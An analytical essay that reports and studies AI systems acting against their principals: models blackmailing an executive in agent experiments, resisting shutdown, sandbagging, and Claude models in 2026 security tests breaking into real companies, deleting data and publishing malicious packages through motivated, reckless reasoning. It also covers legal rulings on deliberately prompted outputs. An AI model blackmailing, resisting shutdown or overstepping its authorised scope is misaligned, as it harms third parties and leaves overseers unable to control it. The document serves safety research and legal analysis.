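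Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, reused the scenario with a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B that they had trained to treat any statement inside a special tag in its prompt as true. They wanted to see whether such statements would change what the model did. Their default scenario gave the model no goal, and it blackmailed Kyle in 11 of the 60 relevant runs. After the researchers added a sentence to the system prompt making its primary goal practical results and business success, "focusing on what works rather than theoretical ethical concerns," blackmail rose to 23 of 60.

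Having a goal did not by itself raise the blackmail rate. The other three goals were to deploy AI quickly, to develop it safely and to keep the firm's client work running without interruption. With these goals, the model blackmailed Kyle in 19 of 180 runs in total, a lower rate than with no goal, although with samples this small the difference may be due to chance. The sentence that raised the rate came close to telling the model to ignore ethics. When the researchers put the same goal inside the tag, as a fact about Alex, the model blackmailed Kyle in 14 of 60 runs, so the sentence's position may have mattered as well as its content.

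One way to estimate the instruction's share is to count how many of the 23 cases would have happened without it, which is about 11 based on the runs with no goal. If the instruction never prevents blackmail, the other 12, or 52%, happened because of it. Epidemiologists use the same calculation to estimate how many cases of a disease are due to an exposure. With only 60 runs in each condition, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a tenth to three-quarters, and 52% may be too high because this goal had the largest effect of the four tested. The designers' scenario was present in every run, so the remaining cases are not entirely the model's doing either.

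Training made a larger difference than any sentence that Sutradhar and Roger added. Playing Alex in the same scenario, the original Qwen3.6-27B blackmailed Kyle in 121 of 240 runs (50%) and their retrained version did so in 33 of 240 (14%), although they had not trained it to avoid blackmail. A much smaller model from the same family did so in 1 of 400 runs, but it may have lacked the skill to see or carry out the plan. Whoever chose the model and its training therefore had at least as much influence on the result as whoever wrote the goal.

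### Whether the model was only following instructions

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare experiments like these with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Those projects collapsed after the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues worry that researchers who look for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that people do not want, may be prompting it in the same way.

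Some critics of AI safety research mainly object that many studies do not rule out an ordinary explanation, which is that models tend to follow instructions. In one experiment on "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to answer questions about dangerous topics incorrectly, and these models gave more wrong answers than models told to answer correctly. This shows that the models could underperform, but a model that was simply obeying would do the same. The critics make a similar point about the story that GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had done the browsing. The prompts and transcript are not public, so it is unclear what other hints the model received.

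They also suspect that the results seem threatening largely because of the cover story. If a model is told to recommend one dessert and also learns that another is better, it may switch between the two. They consider this formally equivalent to many results in the scheming literature, though nobody would call it a threat to humanity. They recommend testing harmless versions of the same conflict.

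This would be a useful control, but it could not settle the matter, because a safety test is partly meant to find out whether a model treats a choice about blackmail differently from a choice about dessert. If a model wavered equally in both cases, the experiment would show that it had no special tendency to scheme, but also that its training had given it no strong objection to blackmail, which would still concern an employer using it as an assistant.

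Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to violence. This is a good reason not to infer a model's inclinations from one performance. It is a weaker reason to discount the danger, because an actor on stage has a fake gun, while a model with access to email can send a real threat. If ordinary users could put the model into the same role by accident, the developer would have to deal with the problem regardless of the model's real character, or whether it had one.

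The same disagreement arose over shutdown. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reported more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, in which several leading models sometimes interfered with their own shutdown to finish a simple task. After the first results appeared, members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team offered a simpler explanation than a drive to survive. They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and found that the model treated the task, a set of maths problems, as its main goal and often mistook the shutdown notice for part of a puzzle. When they told it clearly that complying with shutdown took priority over everything else, it stopped resisting, and the same wording worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The models also complied when told to shut down only after finishing the task, which removed the conflict between the two.

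The researchers who reported the finding agreed that the models were trying to complete a task, and said they had never claimed otherwise. But in their own tests, the clearer instruction did not stop the behaviour in every model. They also said they had found the behaviour on roughly their second attempt, which makes it less likely that it depended on an elaborate search for the right prompt. The published study found that the strength and clarity of the instruction mattered, and that models were less likely to obey it in the system prompt than in the user's message. This was surprising because operators normally put their most important rules in the system prompt.

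Other critics thought accepting the simpler explanation meant conceding the main point. A model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths problems could reason the same way about almost any task, without a separate wish to survive. Adding a sentence about shutdown to the prompt fixes that problem but not the next harmful shortcut, which the prompt's author may not have thought of. Defenders of the DeepMind account replied that it matters a great deal whether the goal comes from the prompt or lasts across conversations. If a clear statement of priorities is enough to control the model, the operator has a practical way to prevent the harm.

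The clarity of the instructions matters more for assigning blame than whether the model had a drive to survive. Someone who gives a model two conflicting orders without saying which takes priority has contributed to whatever it does next. This excuse for the model's behaviour weakens as the instructions get clearer, and it does not apply if the model ignored an explicit statement that shutdown came first. The person who wrote that statement took reasonable care, at least on this point, and the developer has more to explain.

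### A test for dividing the explanation

In 1967 the social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed a way to tell whether someone's behaviour is due to the person or the situation. Suppose John laughs at a comedian. The comedian is probably funny if everyone else laughs too, John seldom laughs at other comedians, and he laughs at this one every time. If nobody else laughs and John laughs at all comedians, the explanation probably lies with John. Kelley called the three kinds of evidence consensus (whether others react in the same way), distinctiveness (whether the person reacts this way only to this thing) and consistency (whether the reaction recurs).

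In AI testing, a tester can measure consensus by giving the same prompt to other models, distinctiveness by giving the same model other prompts, and consistency by repeating the run. Suppose the contractor in the invoice case asked the model only to balance the accounts, and it forged an invoice. The contractor could run all three comparisons before anyone blames the prompt or the model.

| Other models, same prompt | Same model, other prompts | Repeated runs | Likely explanation |
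|---|---|---|---|
| Most forge | It rarely forges | It usually forges | The prompt or scenario |
| Few forge | It often forges | It usually forges | The model, and so its training |
| Few forge | It rarely forges | It usually forges | This model combined with this prompt |
| Few forge | It rarely forges | It forges once in many runs | Chance, or a condition nobody recorded |

People arguing about whether to blame the prompt or the model can easily overlook the third pattern, in which the forgery needs both. Changing either would prevent it, so each has a full share of causal responsibility. The contractor could ask whether the prompt was reasonable to give, and the developer could ask whether a model should respond to it that way.

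The blackmail results do not fit neatly into any single row. The original experiment found blackmail in most models, which suggests that the scenario contributed to it. Sutradhar and Roger found large differences between versions of one model family, which suggests that the model mattered, and a further difference between goals, which suggests that the wording did too. Their retrained model blackmailed Kyle in only a minority of runs under any goal, so a single transcript would have been a poor guide to its behaviour. The shutdown results come closest to the third pattern, because the models differed substantially and the wording changed what they did.

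Kelley's test needs care when applied to language models. When most people react the same way, we usually assume the reaction is normal and look for its cause in the situation. We can't assume this about models, because their developers use similar training data and methods and may all have made the same mistake. If most models blackmail an executive, this shows that the scenario has a strong influence on them, but not that their behaviour is acceptable or that the developers are blameless. Comparing the models with people in the same position, or with models trained differently, would help.

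The choice of comparison prompts can also decide the outcome in advance. If a contractor tries only prompts that put even more pressure on the model, the model will look prone to forgery. If the contractor tries only requests to summarise meetings, the original prompt will look uniquely bad. The most informative prompts change one thing at a time or resemble the model's intended work.

Feffer and colleagues in effect carried out part of Kelley's test on a large scale. Their estimate of the differences between targets measures consensus, and their estimates of the differences between instructions measure something like distinctiveness. But their main formula adds these effects together and has no term for particular combinations of target and instruction, even though the drop in attacks on GLM-5.2 suggests that combinations matter. They also fixed the randomness in most of their runs to isolate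 the effect of the instructions, so the results provide little evidence about consistency. Because adding one target multiplied the variance between models by about forty, their figures describe only the models and instructions in the experiment and can't be applied to other cases as a fixed percentage of blame.

### The comparison with entrapment

People who think a test was unfair to the model sometimes compare it to entrapment, in which the police induce someone to commit a crime and then prosecute them for it. American and English courts treat entrapment differently, and both approaches suggest questions to ask about a test.

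The American federal test for entrapment is mainly whether the defendant was predisposed to commit the crime. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), government agents wrote to a Nebraska farmer for 26 months under the names of invented organisations and a pen pal. He had earlier bought magazines that were legal at the time, and he eventually ordered illegal child pornography from the agents. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction by five votes to four, holding that the prosecution had to prove he was disposed to commit the crime before the agents first approached him, and that his willingness after two years of contact did not prove this.

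A tester can investigate predisposition more directly than the Court could. The Court could not observe how Jacobson would have behaved without the letters, but Sutradhar and Roger could run their model without the results-over-ethics goal, and found blackmail in 11 of 60 runs. This is some evidence of a disposition that the goal did not create. It is hard to decide what corresponds to the time before the government's approach, because a language model does nothing until it receives an input. The nearest equivalent is its behaviour across a range of ordinary prompts, but someone has to decide which prompts count as ordinary.

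English law looks mainly at the conduct of the police. In *R v Looseley* (2001), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, said it was useful to ask whether the police had only given the defendant an "unexceptional opportunity" to commit a crime. An undercover officer had telephoned Looseley and asked for heroin as any customer might, and the Lords upheld his conviction. In a case decided alongside it, officers had offered a man cheap cigarettes and repeatedly pressed him to find them heroin, and the Lords held that the trial judge had been entitled to stop the prosecution.

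By this standard, a request to balance the accounts gives a model an ordinary opportunity to commit fraud, since accounting software gets such requests every day. The blackmail scenario is harder to defend, because few office assistants will ever see an inbox that contains a shutdown notice, a deadline and evidence of an affair, and leaves no promising alternative. The test in *PropensityBench*, where the safe tool kept returning errors while the pressure increased, falls in between, because broken tools and deadlines are common but a researcher arranged for them to occur together.

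Adversarial testing differs from entrapment in what follows if the behaviour was induced. The entrapment defence limits punishment. If the police create a crime, a court may refuse to convict even a person who plainly committed it, because the state should not manufacture offences and then punish people for them. A safety test is meant to predict behaviour, and an unfair test can still do that. Engineers learn how much a bridge can carry by loading it until it cracks, so it would make no sense to object that the load was exceptional.

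An exceptional scenario is a problem for prediction only if someone generalises from it to ordinary conditions. The results-over-ethics prompt is a reasonable way to find out what the model would do for an operator who wrote such a prompt, as some operators might, but a poor way to estimate how often the model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office. Red teamers also have a good reason to go beyond what the police could do under *Looseley*, because criminals who attack a released model will not restrict themselves to unexceptional opportunities. A developer that dismissed every such result as entrapment would ignore the conditions under which its safeguards are most likely to fail.

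## Court rulings on outputs obtained by deliberate prompting

Courts have mostly encountered deliberately prompted outputs as evidence in lawsuits. A publisher that suspects its work was copied prompts the model until it produces the work, then shows the result to a judge. This resembles safety testing because someone seeks an output that the developer does not want, and the developer often replies that the prompts were unfair. But a litigant tests a released product from outside to win a case, whereas a red team usually has the developer's permission and may have the safeguards switched off.

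The main rulings come from copyright, trade mark and defamation law in three countries. None sets a general rule for AI outputs, but the judges faced similar questions about who wrote the prompt, what it contained and where the rest of the output came from.

### Contrived prompts and ordinary ones

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that their models reproduced its articles word for word. OpenAI replied in February 2024 that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products (Carrier Management, 2024). OpenAI used "hack" to mean using "deceptive prompts" that broke its terms of use, not breaking into its systems.

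The Times called the accusation "as irrelevant as it is false", according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025), and pointed to an exhibit of examples in which the prompt gave GPT-4 the opening of an article and the model continued it. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) quotes a different kind of prompt, taken from the complaint, in which a user complains of being stuck behind the paywall and asks for the first paragraph of a feature about an avalanche. An ordinary reader might well type that. Few readers would paste in the start of an article to get the rest, but the rest wasn't in the prompt, so it had to come from the model.

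NPR's *Judge allows 'New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI to go forward* (2025) reports that OpenAI's lawyer argued at a January 2025 hearing that most people do not use ChatGPT to reproduce articles. He may be right, but that affects how often the model reproduces articles, and so how much the Times has lost, not whether the model can reproduce them.

Judge Sidney Stein let the core of the case proceed in April 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Examples Boosted News Outlets’ OpenAI Claims, Judge Says* (2025) reports that the newspapers' examples helped save their claims of contributory infringement, or liability for helping someone else infringe. At that stage a court assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so Stein did not have to decide whether the prompts were deceptive. The Fashion Law's *New York Times Clears First Legal Hurdle in Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2025) notes that he also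 left open whether OpenAI's use of the articles was fair use. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reports that in October 2025 he relied on two ChatGPT outputs about George R. R. Martin's novels in letting a group of authors proceed.

Whether ordinary users extract articles as the Times's prompters did could matter more at a trial, because contributory infringement requires that someone else infringed. If nobody except those prompters had ever extracted an article, there would be no infringement by others for OpenAI to have contributed to.

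Joanna Smith, a judge of the English High Court, looked closely at whether test prompts were realistic in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). Getty, a photo agency, accused Stability AI of trade mark infringement because its image generator, Stable Diffusion, sometimes produced pictures with watermarks resembling those of Getty or its iStock brand. Getty had to prove that each version of the model had produced such a watermark in the UK at least once. Its expert and solicitors obtained dozens of examples, but Stability argued that the prompts were contrived. Stability's expert called the experiments an "adversarial attack", but did not mean this as a criticism. He thought they were valid as "a proof of existence", showing that some prompts produce watermarks but not how often this happens.

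Both sides accepted that the examples would help Getty only if real users wrote prompts of the same type. Smith therefore went through the prompts by type.

| Type of prompt | Smith's finding |
|---|---|
| Captions copied from Getty's website | No evidence that users of Stable Diffusion do this |
| The same captions, reworded by ChatGPT | No evidence, and even more work for the user |
| Invented events described in Getty's house style | No evidence that users write in this style |
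| Short prompts containing "news photo" or "vector art" | Representative of what real users write |

The person who selected or wrote most of these prompts testified that she only wanted to produce watermarks, and would have kept using a prompt that worked even if the pictures were ugly or absurd. Smith still accepted the last type of prompt. A member of the public had used the words "news photo" to generate a picture of Donald Trump behind bars, and others had used "vector art". A prompt written to make a model fail can therefore be realistic if ordinary users use the same wording for their own reasons.

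The judge rejected the copied captions partly because of data on how often real users typed such prompts. Getty had found that 690 of the 470,000 prompts customers typed into its own image generator matched its captions, or about 15 in every 10,000. A sample of 10,000 Stable Diffusion prompts contained only one match of five words or more, "a flower in the middle of the desert", which anyone could have thought of. A red team could compare its own prompts with real ones in the same way if the developer gave it a sample.

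Stability ran its own test, putting 1,000 randomly chosen user prompts through four versions of the model, and got no watermarks. This is weaker evidence than it may seem. If three prompts in every 1,000 produced a watermark, the chance of seeing none would still be

(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

Very rare failures also add up when a product has many users. Getty claimed that people had made 170 million images on Stability's DreamStudio website by October 2022. At a rate of one in a million, about 170 of them would have had a watermark.

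Smith found that at least one real user in the UK had probably obtained a watermark from each of the earlier versions in Getty's experiments. She refused to infer the same about two later versions because 2,600 attempts designed to produce a watermark had failed, Getty had found no example from a real user, and the evidence suggested that Stability had removed watermarked pictures from the training data. Getty got four watermarked images from the later versions in separate tests, but three came from prompts that copied or reworded captions and the fourth from a prompt that named Getty.

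### Who made the output

Developers have argued that users are responsible for an output because they chose to write the prompt, even when the prompt is realistic. A German court rejected that argument on 11 November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued two companies in the OpenAI group over lyrics by nine German authors. SUISA's *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025) reports that ChatGPT could produce the complete text of songs such as Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" from very simple prompts. OpenAI said that users were responsible because the lyrics could not appear without their input, Euronews (2025) reported.

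According to the court's press release, which appears in English in Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, the court held OpenAI responsible because the company had trained its models on the lyrics and was responsible for their design and for what they memorised, and because the models generated the specific content of the answers. The court essentially granted GEMA's requests for an injunction, information and damages, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), though it dismissed a separate claim about altered lyrics that ChatGPT had attributed to the wrong source.

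The ruling does not make operators responsible for everything their models produce. According to the law firm BananaIP's summary, the operator normally controls the act of copying but can lose that control to a user who provokes the output. Simple prompts do not shift control to the user. The distinction makes sense because the prompts differ in who supplies the words. A request for the lyrics of "Männer" contains little more than the title, and the model supplies the rest. A user who pasted in all the lyrics and told ChatGPT to repeat them would have supplied the words himself.

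GEMA's prompts were so simple that the court did not have to decide how much effort counts as provocation. The question may return when GEMA enforces the ruling, because it will have to prove specific prompts, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* points out. The judgment was not final when issued, and the European Audiovisual Observatory thought OpenAI was very likely to appeal.

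In the Getty case, the High Court of Justice reached a similar view under trade mark law. The defendant must itself have used the sign, which requires "active behaviour" and direct or indirect control. Earlier European rulings had found no such use when Google sold advertisers keywords that were other firms' trade marks, or when Amazon stored infringing perfume for another seller. Stability argued that it too was passive and that its users were completely in control, but its barrister conceded under questioning from Smith that this was an overstatement.

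Getty's expert contrasted Stable Diffusion with Photoshop, in which the user places every pixel. He said that a Stable Diffusion user chooses the prompt but not the training data or the filters, and has no control once generation starts. Smith accepted this and held that Stability had done more than provide a neutral tool. Stability still had control, even though its licence terms made users wholly responsible for their images.

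Getty's case was stronger because nobody wants a watermark, which spoils the picture. Smith distinguished watermarks from images that users deliberately seek. Getty itself had accepted that when people prompt the model for images of child sexual abuse, they commit the offence and Stability does not.

Smith also distinguished between releasing a model and helping to make it. Stability had supplied computing power for the first version of Stable Diffusion, but university researchers published it on their own pages. She held that Stability was not liable for that release and was liable only for making the model available through its own services.

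Both sides sought to appeal. In a December decision, the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Smith refused Stability permission to appeal on the trade mark findings. Stability could still ask the Court of Appeal directly, as The IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* explains. The judge let Getty appeal on a separate copyright question, whether the model itself can be an "infringing copy". Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that the hearing would take place in November 2026. In a parallel American case, a federal court in California refused in April 2026 to dismiss Getty's watermark claims, according to Mondaq's *Trademark Law Meets Generative AI*.

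Developers may have a better defence when the prompting is elaborate. In Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023), Peter Henderson imagines a terrorist group that uses a model for recruitment. The developer could argue that the group broke the causal link between the developer and the harm by bypassing the model's safeguards with elaborate prompts or further training. No court accepted this argument in the cases above, and it would seem weaker if a red team had already shown the developer that the same prompts worked.

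### Whether anybody was misled

OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI* even though the prompt was ordinary and the harmful content came entirely from the model. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a gun-rights website, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation. ChatGPT falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of financial misconduct. Walters was not a party to the suit and the complaint did not mention him, according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and on 19 May 2025 a Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

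Cason gave three independent reasons for her ruling, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had repeatedly warned that it could be wrong, and the answer contained contradictions and other signs of error. Riehl also testified that he had not believed it. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes Cason's finding that Walters had no evidence of the procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have followed. Third, Walters had no damages to recover.

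Belief matters so much in defamation because the harm comes from what others think of the person. A copied song, by contrast, infringes copyright whether or not it fools anyone. Confusion often matters in trade mark law, and Smith found that a significant proportion of ordinary DreamStudio users would take a clear watermark to mean that Getty had some connection with the picture.

Cason's first reason depends heavily on Riehl's knowledge, from experience, that ChatGPT made things up. The case would be different if a user had believed the accusation and acted on it. The law professor Eugene Volokh had argued in *Large Libel Models?* (2023) that general disclaimers should not protect AI companies, since people can already be liable for repeating an accusation even if they describe it as a rumour.

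Red teamers are even less likely than Riehl to believe a model's output. Under Cason's reasoning, a false accusation that only they see is probably not defamation. It could still be defamation if a customer saw it.

### Claimants who invite the statement

American defamation law also limits claims by people who obtain the statement themselves. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, treats consent as a complete defence, so a person who invites someone to defame him generally cannot sue over the result. For example, a man who knows that his former employer calls him a thief might ask a friend to telephone for a reference, hoping to create grounds to sue. If the employer repeats the accusation to the friend, the man generally cannot sue over it, because he arranged the call for that purpose. The *Restatement* makes an exception for someone honestly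 trying to find out what another person has been saying about him, so that victims can investigate rumours without losing the right to sue over what they hear.

With a chatbot, the result would depend on who typed the prompt and what that person expected. If Walters had asked about himself and nobody else had seen the answer, he would have had no claim, because defamation requires the statement to reach a third person. If he had then asked friends to repeat the prompt so that he could sue, OpenAI could have argued that he consented to the answers they received. But Riehl asked for his own purposes, so the consent rule would not have helped OpenAI. It would also be odd to treat someone who asks a neutral question for the first time as consenting to an accusation she had no reason to expect.

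A person who consents to a chatbot's accusation by prompting it does not consent to the chatbot repeating it to others. The prompted output may therefore be useful evidence even if it cannot itself be the basis of a claim. Stability similarly argued that Getty had consented to every image Getty's own agents generated for the lawsuit, so those images could not infringe. The judge, Joanna Smith, did not need to decide this because Stability accepted that the images were relevant to what other users might see.

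### The factors applied to one output

No ruling described here combines these considerations into a single test, but they can be applied together to a red-team output. Suppose the contractor in the invoice case also tests whether the office model makes false accusations. A tester gives it a supplier's name and asks it to check the company before a payment. The name belongs to a real company, and the model falsely replies that the company's director was convicted of fraud in 2019.

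The prompt is simple and does not mention a conviction, so under the Munich court's reasoning the operator is responsible for the content. The developer also chose the training data. The tester hoped to catch a false accusation, but the prompt is not contrived, since any accounts clerk might write it. But the tester did not believe the answer, so the director would probably have no defamation claim in Georgia over this transcript. The developer is responsible for the defect in its model, though it may owe the director nothing for this output.

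If the tester had instead told the model to write a newspaper report about the director's conviction for fraud, the accusation would have come from the tester, and the model would only have added details. The developer would still have a problem, because its model will help people write libels, but this is a different failure from inventing a crime in answer to a routine question. Responsibility would also shift if the contractor had first retrained the model on invented scandals, since the developer would no longer have controlled all of the training.

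These considerations can conflict. A tester might use a long, strange prompt that no customer would write and get the director's real home address, which the model had memorised in training. Under the Munich ruling, the developer could argue that the tester had provoked the output and so taken control of it. Under Smith's reasoning, responsibility would lie with the company that chose the training data. It seems fair to hold the tester responsible for extracting the address on that occasion, and the developer responsible for leaving it where a determined person could get it.

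The developer can test whether ordinary users would get the false conviction by running 10,000 supplier checks taken from real customers' prompts. If ten produced a false accusation, a firm that made 5,000 checks a year could expect about five false accusations a year. If a clerk, unlike Riehl, believed one and cancelled a contract, the ruling in *Walters* would give the developer much less protection.

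## Fault when the model was told something false

A test designer can also influence a model by giving it false information. Suppose a company trains locksmiths on a street of empty practice houses and tells a trainee that he may open any door he can reach. Someone has left the gate at the end of the street open, and the trainee wanders through it and drills the lock off a stranger's front door. Few people would call him a burglar. But if he found a warm kettle and a family's post in the kitchen, assumed they were realistic props and went on to open the safe, he would bear some of the blame, even though someone else had left the gate open.

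In four incidents in 2026, Anthropic told its Claude models that they had no internet access and asked them to break into practice targets. The models did have internet access, and they broke into the systems of real organisations.

### The four incidents

Anthropic published the first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, on 30 July 2026. The company had searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic found three incidents across six runs.

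Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Irregular, an outside testing partner, built the test environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but not which systems were in scope or where they could look for the flag. The machines could in fact reach the internet because of what Anthropic describes as a misunderstanding with Irregular. CyberScoop's *Anthropic says its AI accidentally hacked three companies during safety tests* attributes the error to Irregular. The models had their safety training, but not the safeguards that come with released versions.

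Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, had to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. After failing for most of the session, it found a real company online with almost the same name. In four runs it attacked that company, wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, and carried on. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the run that Anthropic later studied most closely, it also deleted a user's account.

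Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is available, expecting the fictional company's computers to install it. It spent much of the run trying to get an account there, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security vendors that scan new packages for malware. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that vendor's database. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the system clock showed 2026, the correct year.

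The third model was an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Its practice target shut down automatically partway through the run. The model went looking for the target, considered at length whether the internet it had found was real, concluded that it was a replica, and broke into an unrelated company's system. It later recognised the name of a real company, declared that company out of scope and stopped.

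In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its July search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task. A fault in Anthropic's testing software stopped it from doing so, and the model tried to give up seven more times. It eventually entered a third party's machine, changed the machine's settings and read one person's personal information.

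Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. In October it disclosed further unintended actions that it considered less severe, some of them on US government websites (Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*).

### From operational failure to misaligned behaviour

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test, and an alignment failure means the model itself behaves in ways its developer does not want. Anthropic had told the models to attack a target and had wrongly said that nothing they could reach was real. Practice environments often include realistic details, so a realistic target was not clear proof that the models had been told something false. The company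 criticised how far Mythos 5 went, but noted that the newest model had stopped on its own and thought this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better.

In a letter of 10 August, the office of US Representative Greg Casar asked for details of any negligence by Anthropic and called for Congress to investigate the company's culpability.

Anthropic had begun to change its position by 31 August. It now suspected the models of motivated reasoning and recklessness, though it also blamed the design of the tests, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*. Anthropic published its full reassessment on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justified their actions, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to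 solve the task even when this could lead to harm. It regretted having made strong claims in July about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

This was only a partial reversal. Anthropic still thought the incidents would not have happened in a properly isolated environment, and it found no sign that any model had pursued a goal of its own or tried to hide what it did. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a letter to Congress that the company later walked back. The letter described the incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". That contrast is misleading because a model can act badly in pursuit of a good goal, just as a driver can speed to deliver flowers on time.

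### Restarting the model with different evidence

Anthropic needed to find out why the models acted as they did, without relying on the models' own explanations. It mainly used resampling, which means restarting a model from a point in a recorded run, often after changing the evidence it had seen, to check whether it acts differently.

The researchers choose a moment shortly before a harmful action and delete everything in the transcript after it. They then edit what the model has just seen, for example by adding a genuine security certificate to a server's reply. They run the model from that point many times, because the same model can respond differently to the same text. If they want to follow it for several steps, another Claude model invents the replies of the computers it contacts. A further model reads the results and classifies whether the harmful action occurred. Finally, the researchers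 compare the rate with the rate from the unedited transcript:

effect of the edit = rate with the edit − rate without it.

If Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought the internet was simulated, evidence that the internet was real should have made it attack less. Anthropic tested this by adding such evidence when the model was about to commit to publishing the package. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%.

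| Model | Change to the transcript | Reruns in which it acted against the target |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet is real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host is live and not a replica | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company has existed for years | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
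| Opus 4.7 | A note to the model forbidding access | 0% |

The plain statement stopped Mythos 5 from uploading the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns the model looked for a simulated way to do so. Its belief therefore did affect its behavior, but doubt was not enough to stop it. It behaved like someone who would not knowingly harm a stranger but would risk doing so.

Opus 4.7 responded to different information. It already accepted that the company was real, so a company record offering further proof made almost no difference, but a notice forbidding access made a large difference. Most of the remaining 23% involved reading pages or data, and only about 2% of reruns involved changing data, scanning, or trying to get past access controls. The published percentages are consistent with samples of 48 reruns. Samples that small could easily miss a true difference of ten percentage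 points, so the result shows only that the company record had no large effect.

The research model's decision to stop was less reassuring than it had looked in July. When Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it had recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. Replacing the company's name with an invented one lowered the rate to 0%, and adding a statement to the model's reasoning that the situation was real raised it to 100%.

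The 5.5% figure does not mean that the model would almost never have stopped. If every further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of stopping within 120 actions would be

1 − (1 − 0.055)¹² ≈ 49%.

But the decisions may not be independent. The reasoning that led a model to continue once may lead it to continue again, possibly indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which description is more accurate.

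Resampling also provides evidence about the effect of leaving the scope out of the prompt. In July, Anthropic thought that a prompt explaining what was in and out of scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. In the reruns, Mythos 5 stopped immediately 90% of the time when the last thing it had read was a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task, and 40% of the time when it had taken three turns since the reminder. The active part of each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so an instruction at the start might have had much less effect by the time it mattered. But the reruns began after the model had already taken this course, and an instruction at the start might have prevented that.

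A general weakness of the method is that the edited transcript still contains the model's earlier misconduct, so some of the model's later behavior may continue that misconduct rather than respond to the edit. The inserted evidence may also look artificial, and the invented replies may differ from those of real computers. Anthropic trusts comparisons between edited and unedited transcripts more than the individual percentages, because an error by the model that classifies the results is likely to affect both sides of a comparison.

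### Asking the model, and looking inside it

Anthropic also interrupted the transcripts with questions. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in as many as 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. About 180 actions later, the figure had fallen to around 15%, even though the model had by then seen more evidence that the internet was real. When the researchers told it that its reply was a private note, it acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers, compared with 13% otherwise.

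In some answers the model conceded a small chance of real harm. When the researchers asked why it was continuing anyway, it withdrew the concession 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. In one exchange it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When the researchers questioned this, it called the number "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

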